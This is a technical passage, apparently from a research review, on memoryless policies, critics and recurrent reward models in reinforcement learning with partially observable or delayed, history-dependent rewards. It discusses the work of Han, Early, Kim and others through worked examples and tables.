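The trip to L helps only because the agent returns to M with the key. The critic must give M the same estimates with or without the key, so it cannot credit the trip with any benefit. In those estimates, the trip just ends where it began and delays any reward by two moves. Changing the exploration rate doesn't help, since right has a higher estimated value than left for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

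Evaluating the current policy instead of the greedy one doesn't help either. Let $V(M)$ be the one-step critic's value of M under the current policy. The estimate for going right exceeds the estimate for going left by $(1-p)(1-\gamma^2 V(M))$, which is positive because no return is above 1. An actor-critic algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values, so it would also drift towards always going right.

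Exploration can hide the failure during training. Suppose the agent picks a direction at random one time in ten and otherwise follows its greedy choice. It goes right with probability 0.95 and earns about 0.17 per episode, because it occasionally gets the key through random moves. Its score falls to 0 when the programmer switches exploration off.

The one-step update causes this, as a smaller example from Singh and colleagues shows. Two observations both lead, without any reward, to the same third observation. A reward of 2 always follows if the third was reached from the first, and no reward follows if it was reached from the second. A one-step method gives the first two observations the same value because it updates each using only the immediate reward and the value of the observation they share.

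A critic that averages complete returns avoids this error. In the corridor, it would rate left above right when $p$ was above about 0.55, and right above left when $p$ was below that. A policy updated gradually would then settle near $p = 0.55$, with a return of about 0.57, which is almost the best a memoryless policy can do.

Eligibility traces are a compromise in which each update also changes the estimates for several earlier steps. Loch (1998), in *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, tested them on a grid world where different positions can look alike. An agent with one-step updates learned to reach the goal only from starting positions within seven steps of it. Traces that covered two, four or eight steps all led to the best memoryless policy. However, that grid world has a good deterministic memoryless policy, unlike the corridor.

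Disagreement between the two kinds of critic can also warn that the policy's input is incomplete. With $p = 1/2$, a one-step critic values M at 0.64, while complete returns from M average 0.71. The two would agree if the cell were a full state. *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory* (Scott, 2022) describes a project at Brown University that aimed to detect aliasing without knowing the true states, and to use the signal to search for a useful memory. A recurrent reward model already has a suitable memory, but such a test could still show that the policy's input lacks part of it.

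### General results on memoryless policies

The corridor is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations may not identify the state. Singh and colleagues show how much reward an agent can lose to aliasing with an example that has only two states, which look the same. In one state, action A earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other. In the other state, action B earns $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

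| Policy | Return | With $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | $R/(1-\gamma)$ | $10R$ |
| Best deterministic memoryless policy, at most | $R - \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | $-8R$ |
| A or B with equal probability | 0 | 0 |
| A and B in alternation, at worst | $-R + \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | $8R$ |

A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, so it earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. Since $R$ can be any size, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The loss of $18R$ is also large relative to the rewards, at nine tenths of the gap between earning $R$ at every step and losing $R$ at every step.

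Alternating between A and B does well because the policy changes with time. Sinha and Mahajan restate both findings for any input that is not an information state. A policy that changes over time can beat every fixed one, and a fixed random policy can beat every fixed deterministic one. They also prove that once a policy may change with time, making it random gives no further advantage. They explain these results by comparing an agent without full recall to a team whose members act at different times and do not share what they know. Each member's best action then depends on the rules the others follow, so solving the ordinary Bellman equation on the aliased inputs no longer gives an optimal policy.

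On some tasks, every deterministic memoryless policy fails. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, describe an agent that has to get from an office to a printer. It is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions, so any policy that always takes the same action in "hall" is wrong in one of them.

Finding the best memoryless policy can be hard. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, study the problem of deciding whether any memoryless policy achieves a given target. The problem is NP-complete for deterministic policies, a result they credit to Littman's 1994 work and an earlier paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. They prove that it is NP-hard for random policies. No known algorithm solves every instance of such problems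 in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

When the policy sees the full state, by contrast, a linear program finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. Adding the memory to the policy's input can therefore make the search easier and the resulting policy better, provided that the memory takes few enough values to list. The hardness results concern the worst case, and many particular problems are easy, such as the corridor, which took one line of algebra to solve.

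### What goes wrong in a critic without the history

Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, study a setting where the critic's difficulties are easier to separate from the policy's. Time is divided into intervals of random length. At the end of each interval the agent receives one reward, which can depend on all the states and actions in that interval. The record of steps since the interval began therefore serves as the memory. The policy sees the current state and the number of steps taken so far in the interval, but not the earlier states and actions.

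Han and colleagues examine off-policy algorithms, which train on old steps from a replay buffer, a store of experience collected under many earlier versions of the policy. The critic in these algorithms normally estimates $Q(s, a)$ from the current state and action. The researchers identify three faults in this arrangement.

One problem is called off-policy bias. At the last step of an interval, the critic learns to predict the reward for the whole interval, which includes the effect of earlier steps. Those steps should not influence the last choice, but they correlate with it in the buffer.

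Suppose action $x$ at the last step adds 5 to the reward and action $y$ adds nothing. The buffer holds equal amounts of data from two policies. The older policy earned 0 from its earlier steps and chose $x$ nine times in ten, while the newer one earned 10 from its earlier steps and chose $y$ nine times in ten. The average reward is $5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 6$ after $x$ and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ after $y$. The critic assigns a higher value to $y$, the worse action, because $y$ mostly appears in the data after good earlier steps.

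Fresh data from the current policy does not solve every problem. In an example from their appendix, every interval has two steps and the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. At A it can choose $a_0$, which is worth 0.01 and leads to C, or $a_1$, which is worth 1 and leads to D. At B its only action is worth −1 and also leads to D. Nothing further happens at C or D, but the agent receives the total for both steps only when it is in one of those states.

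The right choice at A is obviously $a_1$. The critic, however, has a single value for D, which mixes the arrivals from A with those from B. If the policy chooses $a_1$ with probability $p$, the average reward on leaving D is

$$Q(D) = \frac{p \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{p + 1} = \frac{p-1}{p+1}.$$

Han and colleagues give this value as $\tfrac12(p-1)$, but either formula leads to the same conclusion. $Q(D)$ is never above 0, so the critic values $a_1$ at 0 or less and $a_0$ at $0.01\gamma$. The next policy update switches to $a_0$, even if the policy was already optimal. The return then falls from 0 to $-0.495\gamma$, and further updates leave it there. Han and colleagues call this fixed-point bias because the learning rule settles on the wrong values.

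The policy in this example needs no memory, because its only real choice comes at A, where the state contains all the information needed. The aliasing occurs at D, where the policy has nothing to decide, and it causes harm only through the critic.

The remaining problem is noise. The reward is zero at most steps, and the total for each interval arrives at its last step. A critic trained on small random batches of these steps gets a noisy signal, and its noisy estimates make the policy updates erratic. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance dropped severely with intervals of only five steps.

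### Giving the history to the critic alone

Their remedy is a critic $Q(\tau)$ that takes as input all the steps of the current interval, including the current state and action, while the policy's input stays the same. This is possible because the agent uses the critic only during training. The same arrangement is useful in other tasks where more information is available during training than the policy will have afterwards.

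Han and colleagues prove that the learning rule converges only to the correct values if the critic stores a separate value for each possible sequence of steps and the buffer contains all of them. Once the input includes the sequence so far, the distribution of what follows depends only on the environment and the current policy, so it no longer matters which older policy collected the data. In the example with A and B, the critic now distinguishes reaching D via A from reaching it via B. It assigns $a_1$ a value of $\gamma$ and $a_0$ a value of $0.01\gamma$, and the policy learns the right action in one update.

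A network that reads long sequences is slow to train, and its errors still pass into the policy. Han and colleagues therefore split the critic into a history term and a current term:

$$Q(\tau_{\text{past}}, s_t, a_t) = H(\tau_{\text{past}}) + C(s_t, a_t).$$

$H$ does not depend on $a_t$, so only $C$ affects how the policy should change. In their measurements, this made the policy updates less noisy. They also add a penalty that pulls the value of $H$ on a complete interval towards that interval's actual reward. Without the penalty, $H$ could include credit that belongs to the current action.

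The split forces the difference in value between two actions to be the same whatever the history. In the corridor, if the agent plays optimally afterwards, going right rather than left gains 0.19 with the key and loses 0.154 without it. No choice of $H$ and $C$ can represent both numbers. A history-dependent critic without the split could, but a memoryless policy would still have to compromise between the two cases and could earn at most 0.572.

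### Experiments with rewards every 15 to 20 steps

Han and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated robots that learn to move. These tasks usually give a reward at every step, but in the main experiment the agent received the sum of those rewards once every 15 to 20 steps, with the interval's length drawn at random. All the agents used soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, and differed in the critic. One had the ordinary critic, one had a recurrent critic that took the interval so far as input, and the others had split critics with different history terms.

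The agents with history-dependent critics outperformed the ordinary one. On the harder tasks, the split critics also learned faster and more steadily than the plain recurrent critic. In the version that did slightly better than the rest, $H$ was a sum of scores for single steps and for pairs of neighbouring steps, not a recurrent network. A simpler $H$ can represent fewer reward rules but is easier to train, and here ease of training mattered more. The penalty on $H$ mattered most for the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, especially with the more complex history terms.

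With a fixed interval of 20 steps, the split critics performed almost as well as an agent that had trained for a million steps with a reward at every step. They also beat three earlier methods for delayed rewards. LIRPG and RUDDER learned slowly on all five tasks, perhaps because they cannot reuse old data. IRCR, which replaces the delayed reward with a smoothed guidance reward, did well on the Hopper task but badly on several others. The split critics kept their advantage when each reward also covered up to ten steps from before its interval.

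In these main tasks, the reward is a plain sum of step rewards, and the best policy needs only the present state. Unlike Early and colleagues' comparison of agents trained with and without the hidden state, the results therefore measure the harm of withholding the history from the critic, not from the policy.

Han and colleagues also tried rewards that are not sums. One was ten times the best step reward in the interval, and another was based on the square of the average. The split critics again did better than both the recurrent and the ordinary critic.

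In another test, a point on a 100-by-100 grid had to find a target area at the right-hand edge, about 95 steps away by the shortest path. Every 20 steps it received a reward for the furthest strip of the grid it had visited in that interval, minus 10 if it had not reached the target. Here too, a policy that has learned the way to the target does not need its history. A split critic whose history term only added up scores for single steps beat the alternatives by a large margin.

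### When the best action does not depend on the past

In some tasks, the policy loses nothing when it cannot see the memory. This happens, for example, when the state and the time already determine the memory, as the step count determined the key in the corridor. Even when the memory carries extra information, the best action may not depend on it, and Han and colleagues tried to characterise the rewards for which this is true.

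They first show that their setting always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state and the earlier steps of the current interval. For some rewards, however, no policy that ignores those earlier steps is optimal. In their example, the agent starts at $A_0$ or $A_1$ with equal probability, moves to B, and there chooses $b_0$ or $b_1$. The reward is 1 if the two indices differ and 0 if they match. A policy that remembers the start can always earn 1, while any policy that sees only B earns 1/2 on average.

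To exclude such cases, they require the reward to be past-invariant. Take two pasts $u$ and $v$ of equal length, and two futures $f$ and $g$ of equal length, such that either future can follow either past. Write $r(u, f)$ for the reward when $f$ follows $u$. Then

$$r(u, f) > r(u, g) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(v, f) > r(v, g).$$

The condition is that the past may change how much each future is worth, but not which of two futures is worth more. The corridor violates it because going right at once is better than going left first with the key, but worse without it.

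They derive their Fact 3 from this condition. For any policy that sees only the state and the step count within the interval, the ranking of actions by $Q$ at a given state and step count is the same for every past. Improving the policy using the critic's values for any one past therefore improves it for all of them. Their guarantee that training never makes the policy worse depends on this step.

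The condition is too weak to support it, because an action usually leads to a random future. Suppose an agent in some state can take a safe action that always leads to a middle outcome, or a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a low or a high outcome.

| | Low | Middle | High | Average of low and high | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one past | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | risky |
| After another past | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 | safe |

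The three outcomes have the same order in both rows, so the reward is past-invariant, yet the better action differs between them. If the two pasts are equally likely, a policy with the memory earns 7 on average, while one without it earns 5, whichever action it chooses and however it randomises.

Han and colleagues' proof has a gap in the step from single futures to averages. They write $Q$ as an average of $r$ over the random continuations of the interval, then infer that the order of the averages does not depend on the past because the order of $r$ does not. This follows if each action leads to exactly one continuation, but it can fail if the transitions, the policy or the interval length is random.

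One of their test rewards has the same problem. Apart from a factor of ten, it is the highest step reward in the interval. Suppose a safe action leads to a step reward of 6, and a risky one leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the highest step reward so far is 0, the safe action gives an interval reward of 6 and the risky one gives 5 on average. If the highest so far is already 6, the safe action leaves it at 6, while the risky one raises it to 8 on average.

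This reward also fails the strict definition of past-invariance, although Han and colleagues say it qualifies. If an earlier step was worth 10, a preference between 5 and 3 becomes a tie. Such gambles may rarely matter in simulated robots with nearly predictable physics, which would fit the good results.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that some past-invariant rewards still call for a policy with memory. They describe such cases as bizarre and restrict their method to policies without memory. In their example, the first action sets a positive number $i$, and the second action multiplies it by $+1$ or $-1$ to give the reward for the interval. Choosing $-1$ also makes a reward of 5 available in the next interval.

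Suppose $i$ can be 10 or 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and two steps per interval, and count rewards from the end of the present interval. If $i = 10$, action $+1$ returns 10 and action $-1$ returns $-10 + 0.81 \times 5 = -5.95$, so $+1$ is better. If $i = 1$, $+1$ returns 1 and $-1$ returns $-1 + 4.05 = 3.05$, so $-1$ is better. This example involves no randomness. The proof of Fact 3 leaves out the rewards of later intervals because they do not depend on the past, but they do depend on the action. When the past changes the size of the present reward, these later rewards can determine which action is better.

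### A condition that is enough

Han and colleagues also define strong past-invariance, in which the past changes neither which of two futures has the higher reward nor by how much. They state that this guarantees an optimal policy that needs only the state and the step count. A weighted sum of step rewards has this property if the weights depend only on each step's position in the interval.

A somewhat weaker condition also suffices, and it applies to any reward model with a memory. Let $\tau$ be a history that ends in state $s$ at time $t$, let $\omega$ be a possible future from there, and let $G(\tau, \omega)$ be the discounted reward still to come. Suppose that for all such histories and futures

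$$G(\tau, \omega) = \alpha(\tau)\, F_{s,t}(\omega) + \beta(\tau), \qquad \alpha(\tau) > 0.$$

The past may change the values of futures from the same state and time only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.

To see why this is enough, consider a plan, meaning a rule that chooses every later action in the light of what happens after time $t$. Because of the spectator condition, the environment does not respond to the memory. A plan therefore leads to the same probabilities of futures after every history that ends in $s$ at time $t$. Taking the average over futures gives

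$$\mathbb{E}[G(\tau, \omega)] = \alpha(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}[F_{s,t}(\omega)] + \beta(\tau).$$

The plans thus have the same ranking after all these histories, so the same first action is best after each one. In the augmented process, a policy that takes a best action at every step is optimal, and here it can find that action from $s$ and $t$ alone. If the ranking is also the same at all times, the policy needs only $s$.

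The gamble fails this test. The low outcome is worth 0 in both cases, so the constant must be zero, and the high outcome is worth 10 in both, so the scale must be one. The middle outcome would then have to stay at 1, but it becomes 9. The example with the number $i$ also fails, because the past rescales the reward of the present interval but not the later reward of 5.

The condition would also be necessary if an agent could choose among all possible gambles over futures. By a standard result of expected-utility theory, two non-constant utility functions rank all gambles the same way only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. Real tasks offer far fewer choices, so a policy may not need the memory even when the condition fails.

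The policy needs to know the present mood only in some cases. Under the formula $r \cdot c^{\mu}$, a mood that never fades multiplies all later rewards by the same positive factor. If later events change the mood only by adding to it, the policy does not need to know the present mood. With $c = 2$, a positive mood that fades favours immediate rewards over later ones. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the choice is between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 at the next step. In a neutral mood, waiting is better because it is worth $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. In a mood of 1 that fades to 0 by the next step, the immediate reward is worth 2, so taking it is better.

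The peak-end rule requires a memory even without chance or discounting. Suppose an agent must choose between two steps with discomfort 7 and then 1, or two steps with 4 and then 3. If there has been no discomfort so far, the final scores are $(7+1)/2 = 4$ and $(4+3)/2 = 3.5$, so the second option is better. If the worst discomfort so far was 8, they are $(8+1)/2 = 4.5$ and $(8+3)/2 = 5.5$, so the first is better, because the earlier peak exceeds the 7 and only the ending affects the score. A policy that cannot see the worst discomfort so far cannot distinguish these cases.

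## Training an agent on a recurrent reward model and its memory

A recurrent reward model already computes the memory that the policy lacks, so the simplest remedy is to give the policy that memory. Early and colleagues did this with a network that outputs the rewards during policy training and also supplies its memory as part of the agent's input. Previous methods had used a learned model for either rewards or memory, but not both. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because the agent can treat the environment and network together as it would any other environment.

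### The procedure

1. Collect trajectories and obtain a return label for each one.
2. Train the LSTM, its starting memory $h_0$ and the small network that outputs rewards to match the labels. Keep the version with the lowest error on held-out trajectories and freeze its weights.
3. Put a small program, called a wrapper, between the agent and the environment. At the start of every episode, it resets the environment, sets the memory to $h_0$ and gives the agent $(s_0, h_0)$.
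4. When the agent chooses $a_t$, the wrapper computes the new memory $h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$ and the reward $R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$. It lets the environment move to $s_{t+1}$, then gives the agent the reward and the pair $(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$.
5. The agent stores the step in its replay buffer and learns from it in the usual way.

In the corridor, the buffer then stores visits to M before and after the key as different inputs, $(M, 0)$ and $(M, 1)$, so the critic can give them different values. The wrapper must also carry the LSTM's cell vector from step to step, whether or not the agent receives it.

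Early and colleagues used two standard agents, a deep Q-network (DQN) for discrete actions and soft actor-critic for continuous controls, both with a discount factor of 0.99. A DQN does Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates. Each DQN run lasted 400 episodes of 100 steps, or 40,000 steps, and the buffer had room for 50,000, so the agent could reuse memories from its first episode until the end of training. These memories stayed correct only because the reward model's weights were frozen.

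### What the memory holds in three designs

Early and colleagues treat fitting rewards to return labels as multiple instance learning, where each label applies to a bag of items and the model must infer something about the individual items. *SafeMIL* (2025), a method for learning safe behaviour from recorded trajectories, uses the basic form, in which a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. The items have no order and do not affect one another, so the model needs no memory. In a trajectory with a key and a treasure, the order of the steps matters, so Early and colleagues process them with an LSTM.

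They compare three designs. In the first, the Embedding Space LSTM, a small network reads the memory after the last step and predicts the return of the whole trajectory. The model never predicts a reward during training. Afterwards, the reward for step $t$ is computed as $g_{t+1} - g_t$, where $g_t$ is the return that the same network predicts from $h_t$, the memory before step $t$, and $g_0$ is set to 0. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tasks with delayed rewards, had already computed rewards from an LSTM's return predictions in this way.

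The Instance Space LSTM predicts a reward from the memory at every step, and training compares the sum of these rewards with the label. The third design adds a skip connection, which also feeds features of the current state and action directly to the small network.

These choices change what the memory has to contain. Suppose the agent has the key and has spent 30 steps in the treasure zone, each worth 1. The difference model's memory must reflect the total of 30, because the model predicts the return from its memory alone. The plain per-step model doesn't need to keep the total, but its memory must show that the agent has the key and is now in the treasure zone. With the skip connection, the memory needs to record only the key, since the features give the position. In the largest task, the small network received 64 features and 2 memory values in the skip-connection model, but only the 2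 memory values in the plain per-step model.

In theory, any of these memories is enough if the policy receives all of it, but some are harder to use than others. With the difference model, the agent's input keeps changing as reward accumulates, and the agent has to learn to ignore that change because the best action is the same after 30 rewarded steps as after 31.

The difference model has a worse problem with the rewards themselves. Without discounting, the differences add up to $g_T$, which training has matched to the label. An agent with a discount factor instead maximises

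$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (g_{t+1} - g_t) = \gamma^{T-1} g_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} g_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, the final prediction has a weight of 0.37, and the intermediate predictions share the other 0.63. If all training trajectories have the same length, training never compares an intermediate prediction with a label. The model could predict a return of 5 as soon as the agent picks up the key and lower it later if the agent never reaches the treasure. This would cause no training error, but the agent would receive a reward of 5 for the key and a penalty only much later. The per-step models also have no labels for single steps, but every reward they predict counts toward the total. A reward of 5 for the key would therefore cause an error on every trajectory in which the agent picks up the key but earns nothing, unless the model also learned to cancel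 it with a penalty of 5.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a similar problem in process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Each instance is a prefix (the solution up to some step), and the only label is whether the whole solution is right. The last prefix alone determines that label, so a model can fit the labels perfectly by attending to it and learn nothing reliable about earlier prefixes.

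### Five tasks with a hidden variable

Early and colleagues tested the designs on four navigation tasks and a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task. In the navigation tasks, the agent moves around a 1-by-1 square. It can stand still or move 0.1 in one of four directions, with a little random noise, and its state contains only its position.

| Task | Hidden variable | Reward |
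|---|---|---|
| Timer | Number of steps so far | In the treasure zone, −1 per step up to step 50 and +1 per step afterwards |
| Moving | Position and velocity of the treasure zone | +1 per step in the zone, which slides left and right |
| Key | Whether the agent has the key | +1 per step in the treasure zone, but only with the key |
| Charger | Charge, which grows by 0.02 per step in a charging zone, up to 1 | The current charge, for each step in the treasure zone |
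| Lunar Lander | Number of steps on the landing pad, up to 50 | First for staying on the pad, then for taking off and hovering |

In Timer and Moving, the hidden variable depends only on time, so a policy with a clock would need no other memory. In the other three tasks, it depends on what the agent has done. Charger also requires the agent to judge when to stop charging. In hand-scripted trajectories, leaving at the right time earned 44.2, leaving too early earned 33.6, and continuing to charge after the charge was full earned 30.

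The Lunar Lander oracle gives a reward of 1 for each step on the pad until the count of those steps reaches 50. After that, it gives 1 per step for not touching the ground and another 1 per step for being inside a hover zone above the pad. Throughout, it also adds at most 0.2 per step for slow, upright flight near the current target.

For each navigation task, the researchers generated 5,000 trajectories of random actions. Random movement seldom produces interesting outcomes, so they sorted trajectories by outcome and discarded new ones from any class that was already full. In Lunar Lander, random actions would have taken far too long to produce a useful range of outcomes, so they reused 12,000 trajectories from agents trained on the oracle's reward and kept 9,762 after similar filtering. The Lunar Lander reward model therefore learned from data that included competent flying. Anyone without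 an oracle would need another source of good behaviour before training such a model.

Each of the three recurrent designs had a memory that held two numbers, because the researchers knew in advance that two would be enough for every task. They trained each design ten times per task.

### How accurately the models recovered the rewards

Early and colleagues compared the recurrent models with one that has no memory and scores each step by itself. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out trajectories.

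| | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return error** | | | | | |
| No memory | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Difference of returns | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Reward per step | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Reward per step, skip connection | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| **Reward error** | | | | | |
| No memory | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
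| Difference of returns | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Reward per step | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Reward per step, skip connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The Lunar Lander reward errors are in units of $10^{-5}$, and both kinds of Lunar Lander error are for rewards divided by 100. In Timer, where returns lie between −50 and 50, the typical error in the return was about 11 points without a memory and 0.8 with the skip-connection model. In Lunar Lander, it was about 150 and 70 points, respectively.

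Models that predicted returns well did not always predict step rewards well. The difference model predicted returns best in Key and Lunar Lander. But its step rewards in Key were hardly better than those of the model without a memory, and in Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander they were far worse. One would expect this, because the model's intermediate predictions were never checked against labels.

The Lunar Lander errors make the models look better than they were, because they average only the five best of the ten training runs. Early and colleagues explain that many runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to that of the model without a memory. The stuck models predicted more negative rewards, although the true rewards in this task are never negative. An output function that discouraged negative rewards helped some runs but not all. The researchers picked the best five using the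 error in the step rewards, which nobody could compute if people had supplied the labels.

In plots of the two memory values for Key, the skip-connection model's memory separated situations with and without the key. It also varied with the agent's horizontal position and shifted when the agent entered the treasure zone, although the skip connection meant the memory didn't need either piece of information. In Timer, the memory moved along a curve as time passed, and neighbouring steps lay further apart around step 50, when the treasure changes from harmful to valuable.

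### Agents with and without the memory

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the three recurrent models. For comparison, they trained two other sets of agents on the oracle's rewards, one given the oracle's hidden variable and the other given only the environment state. They scored all agents with the oracle.

Of the three designs, the skip-connection model produced the agents that performed best. Their performance was closest to that of agents given the oracle's rewards and hidden variable, and exceeded it in Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the oracle's rewards but not the hidden variable performed poorly, even though their rewards were correct.

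In Timer, these agents lacked a clock. Suppose an agent that sees only its position walks straight to the treasure in ten steps and stays there. It loses 40 points by step 50 and gains 50 afterwards, for a total of 10. An agent that waits outside until step 50 earns 50 points, but it must then act differently at the same position. Without a clock, the agent can delay its arrival only by moving at random.

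In Key, by contrast, the policy might not need the hidden variable. The agent starts on the left or the right, and the key and treasure zones lie one above the other in the middle. A policy given only the position could go down the side, across to the key and then up the middle to the treasure, without needing two different actions in the same place. If agents failed to learn this, the critic may have been the cause. A DQN's critic uses one-step updates, which gave no credit for fetching the key in the corridor.

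The experiment shows directly that withholding the hidden variable hurts an agent trained on the oracle's correct rewards. The evidence for learned rewards is indirect, because no agent trained on a recurrent model's rewards without also receiving the model's memory. Nor did any agent train on the reward model that has no memory. Agents that received the learned memory did well, and the theory explains why they should need it.

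### Why only one design led to hovering

Early and colleagues broke down the Lunar Lander results by component of the oracle's reward. With all three designs, agents learned to stay on the pad and eventually earned the maximum of 49 points for it, though those trained on the difference model took much longer. In the second stage, agents trained on the skip-connection model earned about 200 points for hovering, which corresponds to about 200 steps in the hover zone at 1 point per step. Agents trained on the other two designs almost never earned anything for hovering.

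The average errors would not have predicted this. The difference model had the lowest return error in this task, and the skip-connection model's reward error was barely below that of the model without a memory. An average over recorded trajectories is a poor measure of whether the model gives the right reward when the agent must take off. The narrow memory may explain part of the gap between the two per-step designs, because to reward hovering, the plain model must compress the craft's position, the time on the pad and everything else relevant into two numbers.

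### Agents that did better than with the oracle

Agents trained on the skip-connection model beat those trained with the oracle on every part of the Lunar Lander reward, most clearly on hovering. This is surprising because the first group learned from an imperfect copy of the reward used to judge them. Early and colleagues examined the best of their learned models to find the cause.

The oracle gave the same reward throughout the hover zone, but the learned model gave higher rewards in the upper half, which encourages the agent to keep the craft away from the lower edge. This helps because the policy is stochastic and gravity can pull the craft out of the zone. The learned model also gave intermediate rewards along a funnel from the pad up to the zone, which may have guided the agent there. It gave small negative rewards near the edges of the screen, where the episode ends if the craft drifts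 out. These were probably too small to matter, since the model's output function multiplies negative values by one millionth.

The researchers conclude that the learned reward was better shaped than the true one, meaning it gave the agent more helpful guidance toward the same goal. They also suggest that the learned memory was easier to use than the oracle's hidden variable. In Timer, for example, the wider spacing around step 50 could make it easier for an agent to tell whether the change was about to happen.

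A more ordinary explanation may be the scale of the inputs. The oracle's hidden variable is a count of up to 100 in Timer and up to 50 in Lunar Lander, while an LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1. Neural networks often learn badly when one input is much larger than the others. In Moving, Key and Charger, the oracle's hidden variables never exceed 1, and the learned models did not beat the oracle. If the wrapper passed on the raw counts, as the published description suggests, the agents with the oracle may have had a badly scaled input.

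Two more runs could distinguish between these explanations, one with the oracle's rewards and the learned memory, the other with the learned rewards and the oracle's hidden variable. Rescaling the counts would be simpler. It is also unclear whether the Lunar Lander comparison covered all ten reward models or only the best five. If it covered only the best five, the selection would have favoured the learned models.

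The better-than-oracle result does not mean that errors in a learned reward are generally harmless. In Key, if the agent stayed in the treasure zone without the key, even the best model's memory could drift into the region that stands for having it.

### From oracle labels to people's preferences

All the labels in these experiments came from an oracle that gave the exact return of each trajectory. People give fewer and less informative labels, and they make mistakes. Early and colleagues tested only the effect of mistakes, by swapping labels between trajectories in the four navigation tasks. By almost every measure, the skip-connection model with fewer than 30 per cent of its labels swapped still did better than the model without a memory did with perfect labels. They compared the reward models directly and did not train agents on the ones with swapped labels.

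The tasks were also small. Training an agent took about ten minutes in a navigation task and two hours in Lunar Lander, and none of the tasks used images. Each reward model was trained on one fixed set of trajectories and then frozen, so it received no labels for the new behaviour that agents learned from its rewards. Early and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of reward and policy training as future work.

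Kim and colleagues come closest to an independent test of the reward model. They rebuilt the skip-connection LSTM with a larger memory and trained it on preferences between clips instead of return labels. They used both people's preferences and those generated by a script that always chose the clip with the higher task reward.

| Tasks | Labels | No memory | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
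| Mazes | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The agents trained on the LSTM's rewards scored lower in all three groups when the labels came from people. Results with a scripted judge may therefore overstate how well a recurrent reward model would do with human judges. The researchers labeled the data themselves, giving between 100 and 1,000 preferences per task. They often disagreed with the scripted judge, for instance when a robot had come close to the goal but lay on its back. The scripted judge's reward was Markovian, so these tasks do not show how much memory helps when the true reward depends on history.

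### Whether later policies saw the memory

Kim and colleagues used the recurrent reward model but did not add its memory to the policy's state. In their main experiments, the policy and the critic received only the environment state with every reward model, including the transformer, which computed each reward from the last 100 steps.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report that average scores fell when they gave the policy and critic one extra input, the reward the model had predicted for the previous step.

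| Tasks | Reward model | State only | State and previous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | LSTM | 24 | 20 |
| Mazes | Transformer | 49 | 38 |
| Walking and hopping | LSTM | 71 | 52 |
| Walking and hopping | Transformer | 84 | 77 |

They suspect the learning algorithm caused this result, because its settings had been tuned for policies that see only the current state. Either way, the result is weak evidence against sharing the memory, because a single past reward is a poor substitute for it. In the corridor, every reward before the treasure is 0, so the agent would receive "M, previous reward 0" with or without the key and still couldn't tell whether to go left or right.

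In another test, Kim and colleagues used 300 preferences to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. The robot failed to learn this when the reward model had no memory. They argue that the reward must track the number of rotations. They mention no extra input to the policy, so the robot's state, such as its height and speed, may have given the policy enough information about how far the jump had progressed.

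Some later methods use attention but have no running memory to share with the policy. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention weights from a model that predicts future states to estimate which steps were important. These weights guide the training of the reward model, but the trained model computes each reward from only the current state and action. In the experiments in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, the transformer did not receive the order of the steps. The method's documentation recommends adding order information when the reward is non-Markovian.

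A policy can also have its own memory. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained agents to interact with people in a simulated 3D world, using a reward model fitted to human judgements of their behaviour. The agents outperformed agents trained only by imitation, and in some of the tested interactions they succeeded more often than the average human player. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both the policy and the reward model were networks with memory. This differs from giving the policy the reward model's memory, because the policy must learn for itself which past events affect the reward.

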